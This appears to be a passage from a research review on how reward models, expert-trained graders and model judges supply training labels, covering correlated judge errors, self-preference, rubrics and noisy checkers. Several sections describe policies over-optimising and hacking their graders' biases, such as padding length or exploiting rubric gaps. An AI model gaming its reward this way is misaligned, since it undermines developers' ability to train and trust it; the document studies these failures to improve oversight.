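In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues also used models as raters and found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO. They tested one selection rule on policies with up to 7 billion parameters, and it made each cycle about 20 times slower. They think strong pretraining leaves little for clever selection to add. The rule did help one fragile model, a small Gemma that lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs but kept it with selected ones.

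### An experiment with real raters

To find out whether choosing questions by disagreement leaves shared errors in place, researchers would need to vary how questions are selected while people supply the labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) offers a partial template from hate-speech detection, since it compares human with machine labels and active with random selection. For preferences, three versions of the online method could each receive 20,000 human labels. The first would pick pairs at random, the second would pick them by disagreement among heads on a single backbone, and the third would pick them by disagreement among reward models with separately pretrained backbones.

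People who supplied none of the training labels would then compare the policies' answers. They would also judge pairs on which the reward model was confident, including some designed to expose known biases, such as a short correct answer paired with a long wrong one. If the analysis above is right, the single-backbone version would do well on ordinary answers but make more confident mistakes than the version with separate backbones. If all three versions made such mistakes equally often, sharing a backbone would matter little in practice.

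Each test pair would need at least two independent raters, because Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in a single reference can't be told apart from an error shared by all the judges. Two references with independent mistakes solve this, but raters who all favour long answers would make related mistakes. Pairs with a checkable answer avoid that problem. At Lambert's price of about a dollar or more per label, the training labels would cost at least $60,000. With about 800 test judgements per version, a difference of five percentage points would equal two standard errors.

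Researchers could first run a much cheaper check. They could take 400 pairs for which all the heads give one answer about a 95% chance of winning, and ask people from the same pool of raters to choose. If the heads are right, the raters should pick the other answer about 20 times. If they picked it 40 times, that would be very unlikely to be chance, and the heads would all have been overconfident on pairs that the algorithm would seldom have asked about.

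## Grading by a model that has seen a few expert examples

A developer can also save on labels by getting more information from each one. A preference label records only which output won, but an expert's written comments also give the reasons. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used such comments to teach a weak model to grade in the expert's place. Their loop has four steps:

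1. The policy trains against the weak grader until the expert's scores for its outputs start to fall.
2. The expert comments on a fresh sample of outputs and scores them.
3. The researchers update the grader with this feedback, either through its prompt or by fine-tuning.
4. Training continues with the updated grader.

Stopping in step 1 matters because over-optimisation was hard to undo. It took longer to appear with fine-tuned graders, so the researchers updated those at fixed intervals.

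### Two tasks and a simulated expert

In the first setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read alignment research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert. In both settings, the grader started as the same model as the policy.

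Ye and Benton measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (best achievable score − starting score)

The expert gave all these scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. To estimate the best achievable score, the researchers trained the policy directly on the expert's grades. This took on the order of 100,000 grades and added 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Further training made the outputs too similar to one another, so the researchers chose the stopping point by hand. A recovery of 100% therefore means matching this run, which may not be the best possible result.

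The table compares the graders. The savings are relative to training directly on the expert's grades.

| Grader | Stories (Qwen) | Research plans (Haiku) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions, no examples | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric written from 10 graded outputs | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer grades | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| A few graded examples for each task | About 35%, 30 times fewer | No improvement |
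| Fine-tuned, smaller budget | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, larger budget | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The grader in the first row had the same written instructions as the expert, so the low result for stories comes from how Qwen applied them. Haiku did much better, but it graded plans instead of stories, and plans may be easier to grade. Haiku and Opus also come from the same company and may have had similar preferences before Haiku saw any examples. As in the worked example, a better starting guess leaves less for a few examples to improve. Haiku's rubrics did slightly worse than no rubric, but the difference is only 0.7 points on the expert's scale, which means little with one or two runs per method.

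The "few examples" are only those in the prompt. In total, the Qwen run with rubrics used about 3,000 expert grades, mostly to choose between candidate rubrics and to check for over-optimisation.

### Averaging the grades

A language model that grades the same story twice often gives it two different scores. Ye and Benton therefore averaged six grades per story for Qwen and three per plan for Haiku. Averaging brought the grades closer to the expert's, but the policies still over-optimised.

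Random grading errors vary from one grade to the next, so they give the policy no consistent pattern to learn. But if the grader overrates a certain kind of story, it rewards that kind every time, and the policy can learn to produce more of it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that some randomness in the reward can even help. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against a list of criteria. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. The gap between the two scores would have stayed constant if GPT-4o-mini were just equally lenient towards every answer.

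The researchers then left out about half of the criteria at random at each training step. Late in training, the stronger judge gave an average score of 30.1% on the medical benchmark, compared with 28.2% without the omissions, and 57.4% on a science benchmark, compared with 50.4%. They tentatively suggest that the policy could no longer rely on satisfying any one criterion. Leaving out criteria differs from making random mistakes in individual grades, because all answers to the same prompt were graded on the same criteria.

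Better grading does not fix a rubric that omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained policy beat its starting model when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared overall quality without a rubric.

### What the grader learns from

Ye and Benton also trained a Qwen grader to predict the expert's scores but not the comments. It had 20,000 graded stories at the start and 10,000 more at each update, yet the policy over-optimised within 200 steps every time. A grader that learned to reproduce the expert's whole critique recovered about 80% of the gap with 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 more at each update.

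Random error in the expert's scores probably doesn't explain this difference. Repeated scores for one story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, and the score-only grader had almost seven times as much data to average out such errors. Instead, the grader generalised badly from the labelled stories. After each update it agreed well with the expert on current stories, but this agreement fell sharply as the policy changed.

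The two graders also differ in that the score-only grader outputs a number directly, while the other writes a critique first, which may make better use of what Qwen learned in pretraining. Another version learned from the expert's comments without seeing the scores, and it did as well as graders given the same amount of data with both comments and scores. The graders' robustness therefore seems to come from the reasons in the comments.

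The range of labelled stories mattered too. In one test, the researchers restarted the policy's training from the beginning, using graders saved at different stages of the loop. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories. Training with the first grader, which had seen only stories from the untrained policy, did not recover the full gap, but training with the second and third did. These later graders had seen the kinds of story that optimisation produces, but they had also seen more stories overall, so the test does not fully separate the effect of range from that of quantity.

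Fine-tuning needs a fairly large first batch of samples. A small batch made the Qwen grader agree with the expert less than it had before any training. Ye and Benton recommend starting with thousands, which limits the method to experts who can supply that many.

### Examples and rubrics

Putting feedback in the prompt avoids this problem, but the best achievable performance is lower. When Ye and Benton put five complete examples of the expert's grading in the prompt, the policy over-optimised faster than it did with a rubric, even when the examples made the grader agree closely with the expert.

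One possible reason is that the two kinds of prompt rely on different models to generalise. The expert model wrote each rubric after comparing its own critiques with the weak grader's, so the rubric contains the patterns it identified as important. With five examples, the weak grader has to infer which patterns matter, and where the examples leave this unclear, the result depends on its own inductive bias. The rubrics also drew on twice as many examples, so this explanation needs a direct test.

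Rubrics also soon stopped helping. Almost all of the improvement for stories came by the first update, and later rubrics often gave nearly every story a top score. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports a similar plateau, where 70 preference pairs (1.5% of the data) were enough to derive its criteria, and concludes that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. In the story task, however, fine-tuning recovered more than twice as much of the gap as rubrics did, so the expert's feedback contained useful information that the rubrics did not capture.

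### Choosing examples and graders

Only five or ten examples fit in a prompt. Ye and Benton compared three ways of picking them from about 100 outputs, and none was better than the others, either at the start or after optimisation. The first picked at random, the second picked the outputs whose repeated grades varied most, and the third picked those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most.

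The second rule's failure fits the earlier argument that variation cannot reveal a confident mistake. The third rule avoids this weakness by using the expert's grades to find the mistakes directly. It also failed, which suggests that the grader could not make good use of the corrections in its prompt, whichever ones it received.

Two prompts written from the same examples often differed more than the averages for the three rules did. The labels were identical, so this variation comes from writing the prompts. The researchers dealt with it by writing 20 candidate prompts for Qwen (10 for Haiku), testing each against the expert's grades, and combining the best three.

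They ranked candidates by the correlation between the grader's and the expert's advantages. An output's advantage is its score compared with the average for other outputs from the same prompt. If a small training step changes each output's probability π(y) in proportion to the grader's advantage A(y), then

change in π(y) ≈ η × π(y) × A(y)

change in expected expert score ≈ η × average of [A(y) × expert's score for y]

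where η is the size of the step. A positive correlation should therefore mean that training raises the expert's score.

Among rubrics, a higher correlation before training usually led to a better result. But the five-example prompts failed quickly despite high correlations, and the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. Estimates based on this reasoning predicted improvement in most of the cases where the score was falling. Ye and Benton suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long outputs, are the cause.

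The correlation weights each output by its current probability, so it can miss a rare type of output that training later makes common. Similarly, Robometer's overall accuracy hid its errors on wrong drawers.

An average correlation can also hide failures. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each user and measured quality by how closely a text matched what the user had written. For titles of academic papers, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.37 with quality, but the correlation was negative for 37% of individual requests. For product reviews, the models gave almost constant scores for 25% of users. The per-user models chose worse reviews than a single shared model, even though their average correlation was slightly higher.

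### Weighing noise against assumptions

These results suggest that random error was not the main obstacle in Ye and Benton's experiments. Averaging grades did not prevent over-optimisation, and the score-only grader failed despite having far more data. The remaining problem is how graders grade outputs unlike those they have learned from, which involves both inductive bias and gaps in the labels. The later graders succeeded, which suggests that the gaps account for much of this problem.

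Noise still affects how many expert grades are needed. With 800 grades, treated as independent, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.035. With 50, it would be about 0.14, which is larger than the typical differences of about 0.1 between prompts. Many of the expert grades are therefore used to measure the grader rather than to teach it.

The experiments also bear on whether such errors are hard to detect. Checking 100 outputs with the expert after every 50 training steps was enough to notice a fall in quality. Random variation in the expert's scores adds only about half a point of error to an average over 100 stories. But the check shows only that quality is falling. As with the simulated rater of Asghari and colleagues, it cannot reveal the expert's own biases. Human experts would probably be less consistent than Opus, so noise would matter more.

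The evidence comes from only two tasks and one or two runs per method, and the point at which over-optimisation began varied a lot between otherwise identical runs. The large differences, such as 35% against 80%, are more trustworthy than the small ones. Researchers could measure the role of noise directly by comparing graders trained on one expert score per story with graders trained on the average of five scores for the same stories.

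### Labels that the grader misuses

Examples in a prompt can also affect a grader in ways the prompt's writer did not intend. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge four examples of accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When one or two examples showed accepted answers, the judge accepted 55% to 58% of the answers on one benchmark, close to the 56.5% that humans accepted. When three did, it accepted 86%, wrongly accepting 66 of 200 answers and wrongly rejecting 7.

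Only one of the tested sets of examples had three acceptances, and its mix of question types also differed from the others. When an expert accepts half of all answers, four examples drawn at random include at least three acceptances 31% of the time. If the effect is real, this chance imbalance would cause a systematic error by making the grader too lenient in thousands of later grades, even though all four labels were correct.

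A grader may also largely ignore the labels on its examples. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models to predict a user's preferences from four of that user's labelled pairs in the prompt. They then reversed labels in the prompt so that the examples described someone with the opposite preference. A model that had learned from the labels should have reversed its prediction, but about 86% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same.

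The models did use the examples in some way. On one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from about 50% to 97–100%, but accuracy on new prompts was only 52–53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Telling one model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help.

Label noise has almost no effect on such a model, since even reversing the labels hardly affects it. Its errors come from its inductive bias, as they did in the worked example, where the learners with ten labels barely moved from their starting guess.

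Wang and colleagues improved on this by using each pair to change a small part of the model's weights, W:

new W = W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers, and v is a direction associated with high scores. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the labels always affect the model. With this method, changing the labels altered about 78% of predictions, and accuracy on new prompts rose from 53% to 75% on the dataset with the largest gain.

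Changing the weights worked better than adding examples to the prompt, as it did in Ye and Benton's experiments. But these models had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of labels in a prompt. Reversing the expert's verdicts in Ye and Benton's five-example prompts would be an easy way to test whether Qwen and Haiku do.

### Learning one person's taste

A personalised reward model that ignores users' labels can also end up scoring answers the same way for everyone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) examined a method that summarises each user's labelled pairs as a list of numbers and uses the list to score answers. The method worked almost perfectly for a 3-billion-parameter model when simulated users disagreed only about cats and dogs. With four types of user who valued different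 qualities in an answer, it predicted 57.0% of preferences correctly, compared with 57.1% for a model with one reward for everybody. The lists were practically the same for all users at every setting tested.

Kim and Kim addressed this by adding an assumption. They swapped each user's labels to create an imaginary opposite user, then trained the model to give the two users opposite lists. Accuracy rose to 61.6% with no new labels. As with the corrected images in the drawer experiment, a well-chosen inductive bias reduced the error caused by a poor one.

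Real users provide some evidence that a few labels can be enough. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used 15 comparisons from each of 28 volunteers to tailor GPT-4o's answers to them. The volunteers then preferred the tailored answers to the originals 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The method had already learned a set of basic preferences from synthetic data, so it only had to estimate how much each volunteer cared about each one.

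Some of that improvement may reflect tastes that many people share. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models predicted 70% to 75% of personal preferences without any information about the user, because people's individual criteria overlap with common ones such as clear structure. Showing volunteers answers tailored to somebody else would separate the effect of shared taste from that of personalization.

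Simulated users can also miss errors that real ones notice. In interviews for *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), users of a personalised research assistant revealed nine common errors that the automated evaluation had missed. In one, the assistant treated something true of a few of a researcher's papers as true of their work as a whole.

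## Models as judges in place of people

The graders in Ye and Benton's experiments learned from an expert's scores and comments. Many developers skip that step and use a model judge's verdicts directly as labels, so people contribute little more than written instructions.

### How a model produces labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned an assistant on the rewrites. The assistant then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, most of them designed to provoke harmful replies. A feedback model read each pair and one of 16 written principles, picked at random, then chose answer (A) or (B). One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

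Each label was a probability. If the feedback model gave option A three times the probability of option B, the label was 75% for A. The reward model learned from these labels and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied a large part of the data.

When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on them gave extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, and a 99% label to 4.6. Too much training still led to over-optimisation, with the assistant becoming harsh or adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

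Crowdworkers rated the assistant trained on written principles as less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But the two assistants had learned from different instructions. The earlier annotators had picked the less harmful answer, which often meant rewarding an evasive one, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to rate evasive answers lower. The human labels therefore contained a systematic error by the later standard that the written principles did not.

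*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compares human and AI labels more directly. The researchers, at Google, trained policies in the same way on human labels and on labels from the company's PaLM 2 language model, then asked people to evaluate the results.

| Human evaluation | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
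| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The AI labels matched human ones on 78% of the summary pairs, while people matched each other on 73% to 77%. If all the mistakes were independent and people agreed 75% of the time, each person would be wrong about 15% of the time and the model about 10%. The true gap is probably smaller, because Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the annotator was very confident.

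A much smaller PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, yet the policy trained on its labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% achieved with the larger labeler. Most of the small model's extra mistakes seem to have acted like noise. But it was also known to favor answers because of their position, a bias Lee and colleagues reduced by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

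They also tried dropping the reward model and having the small model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from the version with a reward model. Dropping the reward model removes the errors it makes on unfamiliar answers, but the policy then trains directly against the judge's biases.

Current systems often have several layers of judges. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models grade each answer against a list of criteria, and a smaller judge learns to reproduce their median grade. Taking the median removes mistakes made by a minority of the graders, but not those that most of them share. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) also learned from a stronger model, but it can use tools, because judges that only read an answer often misjudge whether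 it meets a mechanical requirement. Grading is cheap enough to repeat throughout training. In an example from *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

### From the judge's assumptions to label errors

A judge's inductive bias becomes systematic label error for the model that learns from its verdicts, because nothing in the labels separates a quirk of the judge from a preference that people hold. (Labels are only one route, since models can also pass on traits through text they generate for training.)

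A synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) has a simple enough form to work this out. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and an AI teacher uses the same weights plus a push of size μ in a random direction. The teacher's labels contain no noise. Since the features are normally distributed, the share of pairs it labels wrongly is

θ/π

where θ is the angle between the true weights and the teacher's. With typical weights, μ = 1 gives an angle of about 13° and 7% wrong labels. A model trained on unlimited labels from this teacher would learn the tilted weights and keep misranking 7% of pairs. Human annotators who flipped 25% of their labels at random would make more than three times as many mistakes, but those would average out.

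The tilt may do little damage. If a policy can move a fixed distance in any direction, following the teacher's weights earns cos θ of the maximum possible true reward, or 98% at 13°. The loss is small because the reward is linear, so more of a good feature is always better. Real features such as length help only up to a point, and a judge that slightly overvalues such a feature can push a policy well past that point.

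A model trained on another model's labels doesn't copy every mistake in them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On questions that the small model got wrong but the large model could answer after training on correct labels, the large model trained on the small model's labels was still right 71.9% of the time. Its pretraining had protected it from much of the systematic label error.

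This protection depends on the two models making different mistakes. The large models gained more from the labels on tasks where they differed more from the small ones. This relation was weaker but remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and gain. The experiments also used ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well, so it may find errors in the judge that fine-tuning would not.

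### Nine judges, two effective votes

Adding judges from other companies is an obvious remedy for one judge's quirks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps by having nine models from seven families label 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

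If each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the average of k judges has an error variance of s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent judges has s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Afrin and Shihab's formula, r is the fraction of each judge's error variance that comes from errors the judges share. On MNLI, r was 0.391, so nine judges provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

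The fourth test in the table uses pairs of answers from RewardBench. Kohli predicted the accuracy of independent judges by simulating votes with each judge's own error pattern at three levels of human disagreement.

| Dataset | r | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
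| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. A developer who accepted unanimous labels without checking them would therefore accept hundreds of times as many errors as if the judges were independent.

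Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.456. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, and no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent judges.

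Some of these errors are debatable. All nine judges missed the human majority's answer on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli also reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for people, based on simulated panels of ten annotators. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100, so each simulated annotator is a mixture of many people. By the formula, nine annotators would provide 3.9 to 5.5 effective votes.

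The comparison treats the human majority's answer as correct, so when most people make the same mistake, a judge that avoids it is marked wrong. The comparison shows that models tend to depart from the human majority together, but it can't show that people share fewer errors than models do.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the test to 32 judges and still found about two effective votes. It also compared the share of judges that chose each label with the share of people who did, so that human opinion wasn't reduced to one right answer. The 32 judges came about as close to the human shares as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. The paper estimated that adding similar judges without limit would raise this to 4.0 at most.

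Changing which judges were on the panel worked better than adding more judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the judges' errors more varied. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and those they added ranked 15th or lower. They picked and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

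A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations labelling shopping data provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed each configuration on its own.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

Models seem to share more of their errors as they improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, most of them through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

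Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and careful people might choose them too. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. In the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

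Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted the mistakes they shared with it, and underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, a policy would gain reward for repeating the judge's mistakes and lose reward for correcting them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Neither study identifies the cause, though overlapping training data is a plausible one.

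More recent judges also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. To check whether such different designs make different errors, the researchers collected the 84 wrong answers about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

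Human raters also disagreed about most of Jev's confident errors, so some of those answers may be defensible. The Decider's released training code uses an OpenAI model to label synthetic examples, which is a possible common source. The developers of Jev and the three language models have not disclosed their training data.

These shared errors limit a popular way to save money, in which a cheap judge handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, such combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, though they often cut the cost by more than half.

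### Judges that favour their own kind

Language models often rate their own answers too highly. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), most models did so even when the researchers hid who had written each answer. But a high rating might be deserved, so a fair test needs an outside standard.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used human choices as the standard for testing model judges. Twelve judges and a team of annotators compared the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The researchers examined 12 combinations of a judge and a related model that had written some of the answers. In nine of them, the judge favoured the related model's answers more than people and unrelated judges did, especially on naturalness and overall quality. Ten of the twelve judges also favoured longer answers more than people did.

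Using an unrelated judge isn't enough to prevent this. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to questions with known solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

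How much self-preference affects training depends on where the answers come from. If both answers in a pair come from the same policy, as in *Constitutional AI*, a fixed bonus for answers from a familiar model cancels out. The judge could still favour whichever answer is more typical of its model family, which would make the policy's output more uniform. If the answers come from many models, the bonus biases the labels and pulls the policy towards the judge's style.

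Length bias differs between model families. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on answers padded with filler. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the padded version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A panel of judges from different families could therefore cancel part of this error, but not the shared mistakes that Kohli measured.

A judge's explanations are a poor guide to these biases. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a judge's explanation could fully support its verdict even when the verdict contradicted human preferences.

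### People and judges on the same items

AI labels are more consistent than human ones. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), single AI annotators had a variance below 0.2, compared with 0.34 for people. *AlpacaFarm* combined several AI annotators and added random noise to imitate human labels. Even one of its best GPT-4 annotators had a bias of 0.33, where bias means disagreement with the most common human choice. This fits Lambert's description of synthetic data as low in noise and high in bias.

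Rao and Callison-Burch provide a newer comparison on the same items. The table shows how often each rater's grade exactly matched the human label, which is the average of several people's grades. They scored each person against the average of the other people's grades.

| What the raters graded | One person | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 51.4% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
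| Single chatbot replies | 63.8% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 64.9% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 61.7% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% |
| Replies in chats with a persona | 72.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% |
| Long answers to questions | 55.4% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% |

The judges did better than a single person on the long answers, but this may not reflect finer judgement. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%.

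The essay grades show how the two kinds of error differ. Of the grades people gave, 36.3% were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for each of the three language models. People's mistakes scatter around the average grade, while the models mostly grade too low. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Harsh grading need not harm training, because taking the same amount off every essay leaves the ranking unchanged. But if good and excellent essays all receive a middling grade, training doesn't reward the policy for writing an excellent essay over a good one.

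A model judge can also agree with people as closely as they agree with each other, and so seem able to replace them, while making different mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language models and people marked answers to riddles from many cultures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people agreed at 0.80, and a model judge agreed with either person at 0.79 to 0.81. But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and each rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with only about 5% of ordinary correct answers. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid unusual solutions even when they were right.

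The judges' disagreements were useful, though. People disagreed about 27% of the answers on which the judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate for the rest. A developer could send those answers to people and catch many of the hard cases, but would miss errors that the judges share.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Once found, a consistent error is easier to correct than a random one, and sometimes a better prompt is enough. In *Judging the Judges*, one prompting strategy raised a Claude judge's score by 11.5 percentage points on a standard test, but another made several judges worse on deliberately tricky pairs. Bai and colleagues made their assistant less harsh by rewriting its principles, which is much quicker than collecting new human labels.

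Developers can also use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. Suppose they want to know how often people prefer answers with lists. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates this share as

average AI label + average of (human label − AI label)

The first average covers all the pairs, and the second covers only those with both kinds of label. If the AI labels favour lists too often, the second term is negative by about the same amount and cancels the bias.

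The number of human labels saved depends on how often human and AI labels agree. Suppose each kind splits evenly between the two options, and they match on 78% of pairs, as in Lee and colleagues' summaries. With unlimited AI labels, the correction makes an estimate from 100 human labels as precise as one from about 114 human labels alone. Giving the AI labels their best weight, instead of full weight, raises this to about 146. If the labels matched on 95% of pairs, the best weight would raise it to more than 500.

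Kohli cites a related 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Part of the difficulty is that people's random mistakes also lower their agreement with the judge. When human labels are noisy, removing the judge's bias takes almost as many labels as not using a judge at all.

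## Automatic checkers and rewards given at random

When a task has a definite answer, a checker can replace human and model judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy writes several answers to a maths or programming problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. People still have to supply the problems, reference answers and tests, but the checker can use one reference answer to grade any number of outputs.

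Many RLVR experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It trains on each answer's advantage over the other answers to the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation in the group)

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

This kind of training tests what a model can do more directly than what it values. People with different values agree on the sum of two numbers, so a faulty reward is a mistake rather than a matter of taste. Researchers can therefore plant a known error in the checker, train a policy, and measure the damage with a correct checker.

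### Random mistakes by the checker

A checker makes a false negative when it rejects a correct answer, for example because it expects "0.5" and the model writes "1/2". It makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes. In one of them, a rule-based maths checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model in the same role produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

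If the mistakes are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

J is the fraction of the original signal that remains after the mistakes. If 40% of rewards are flipped, correct answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so J is the difference, 0.2. Random flips shrink a majority in human preference data by the same factor, 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction flipped. J is zero when half the rewards are flipped, and above that rate training favours wrong answers.

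Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal further on hard problems. In large groups, flipping 40% of the rewards leaves 20% of the signal when the policy gets half of its answers right, but only 12% when it gets one in ten right.

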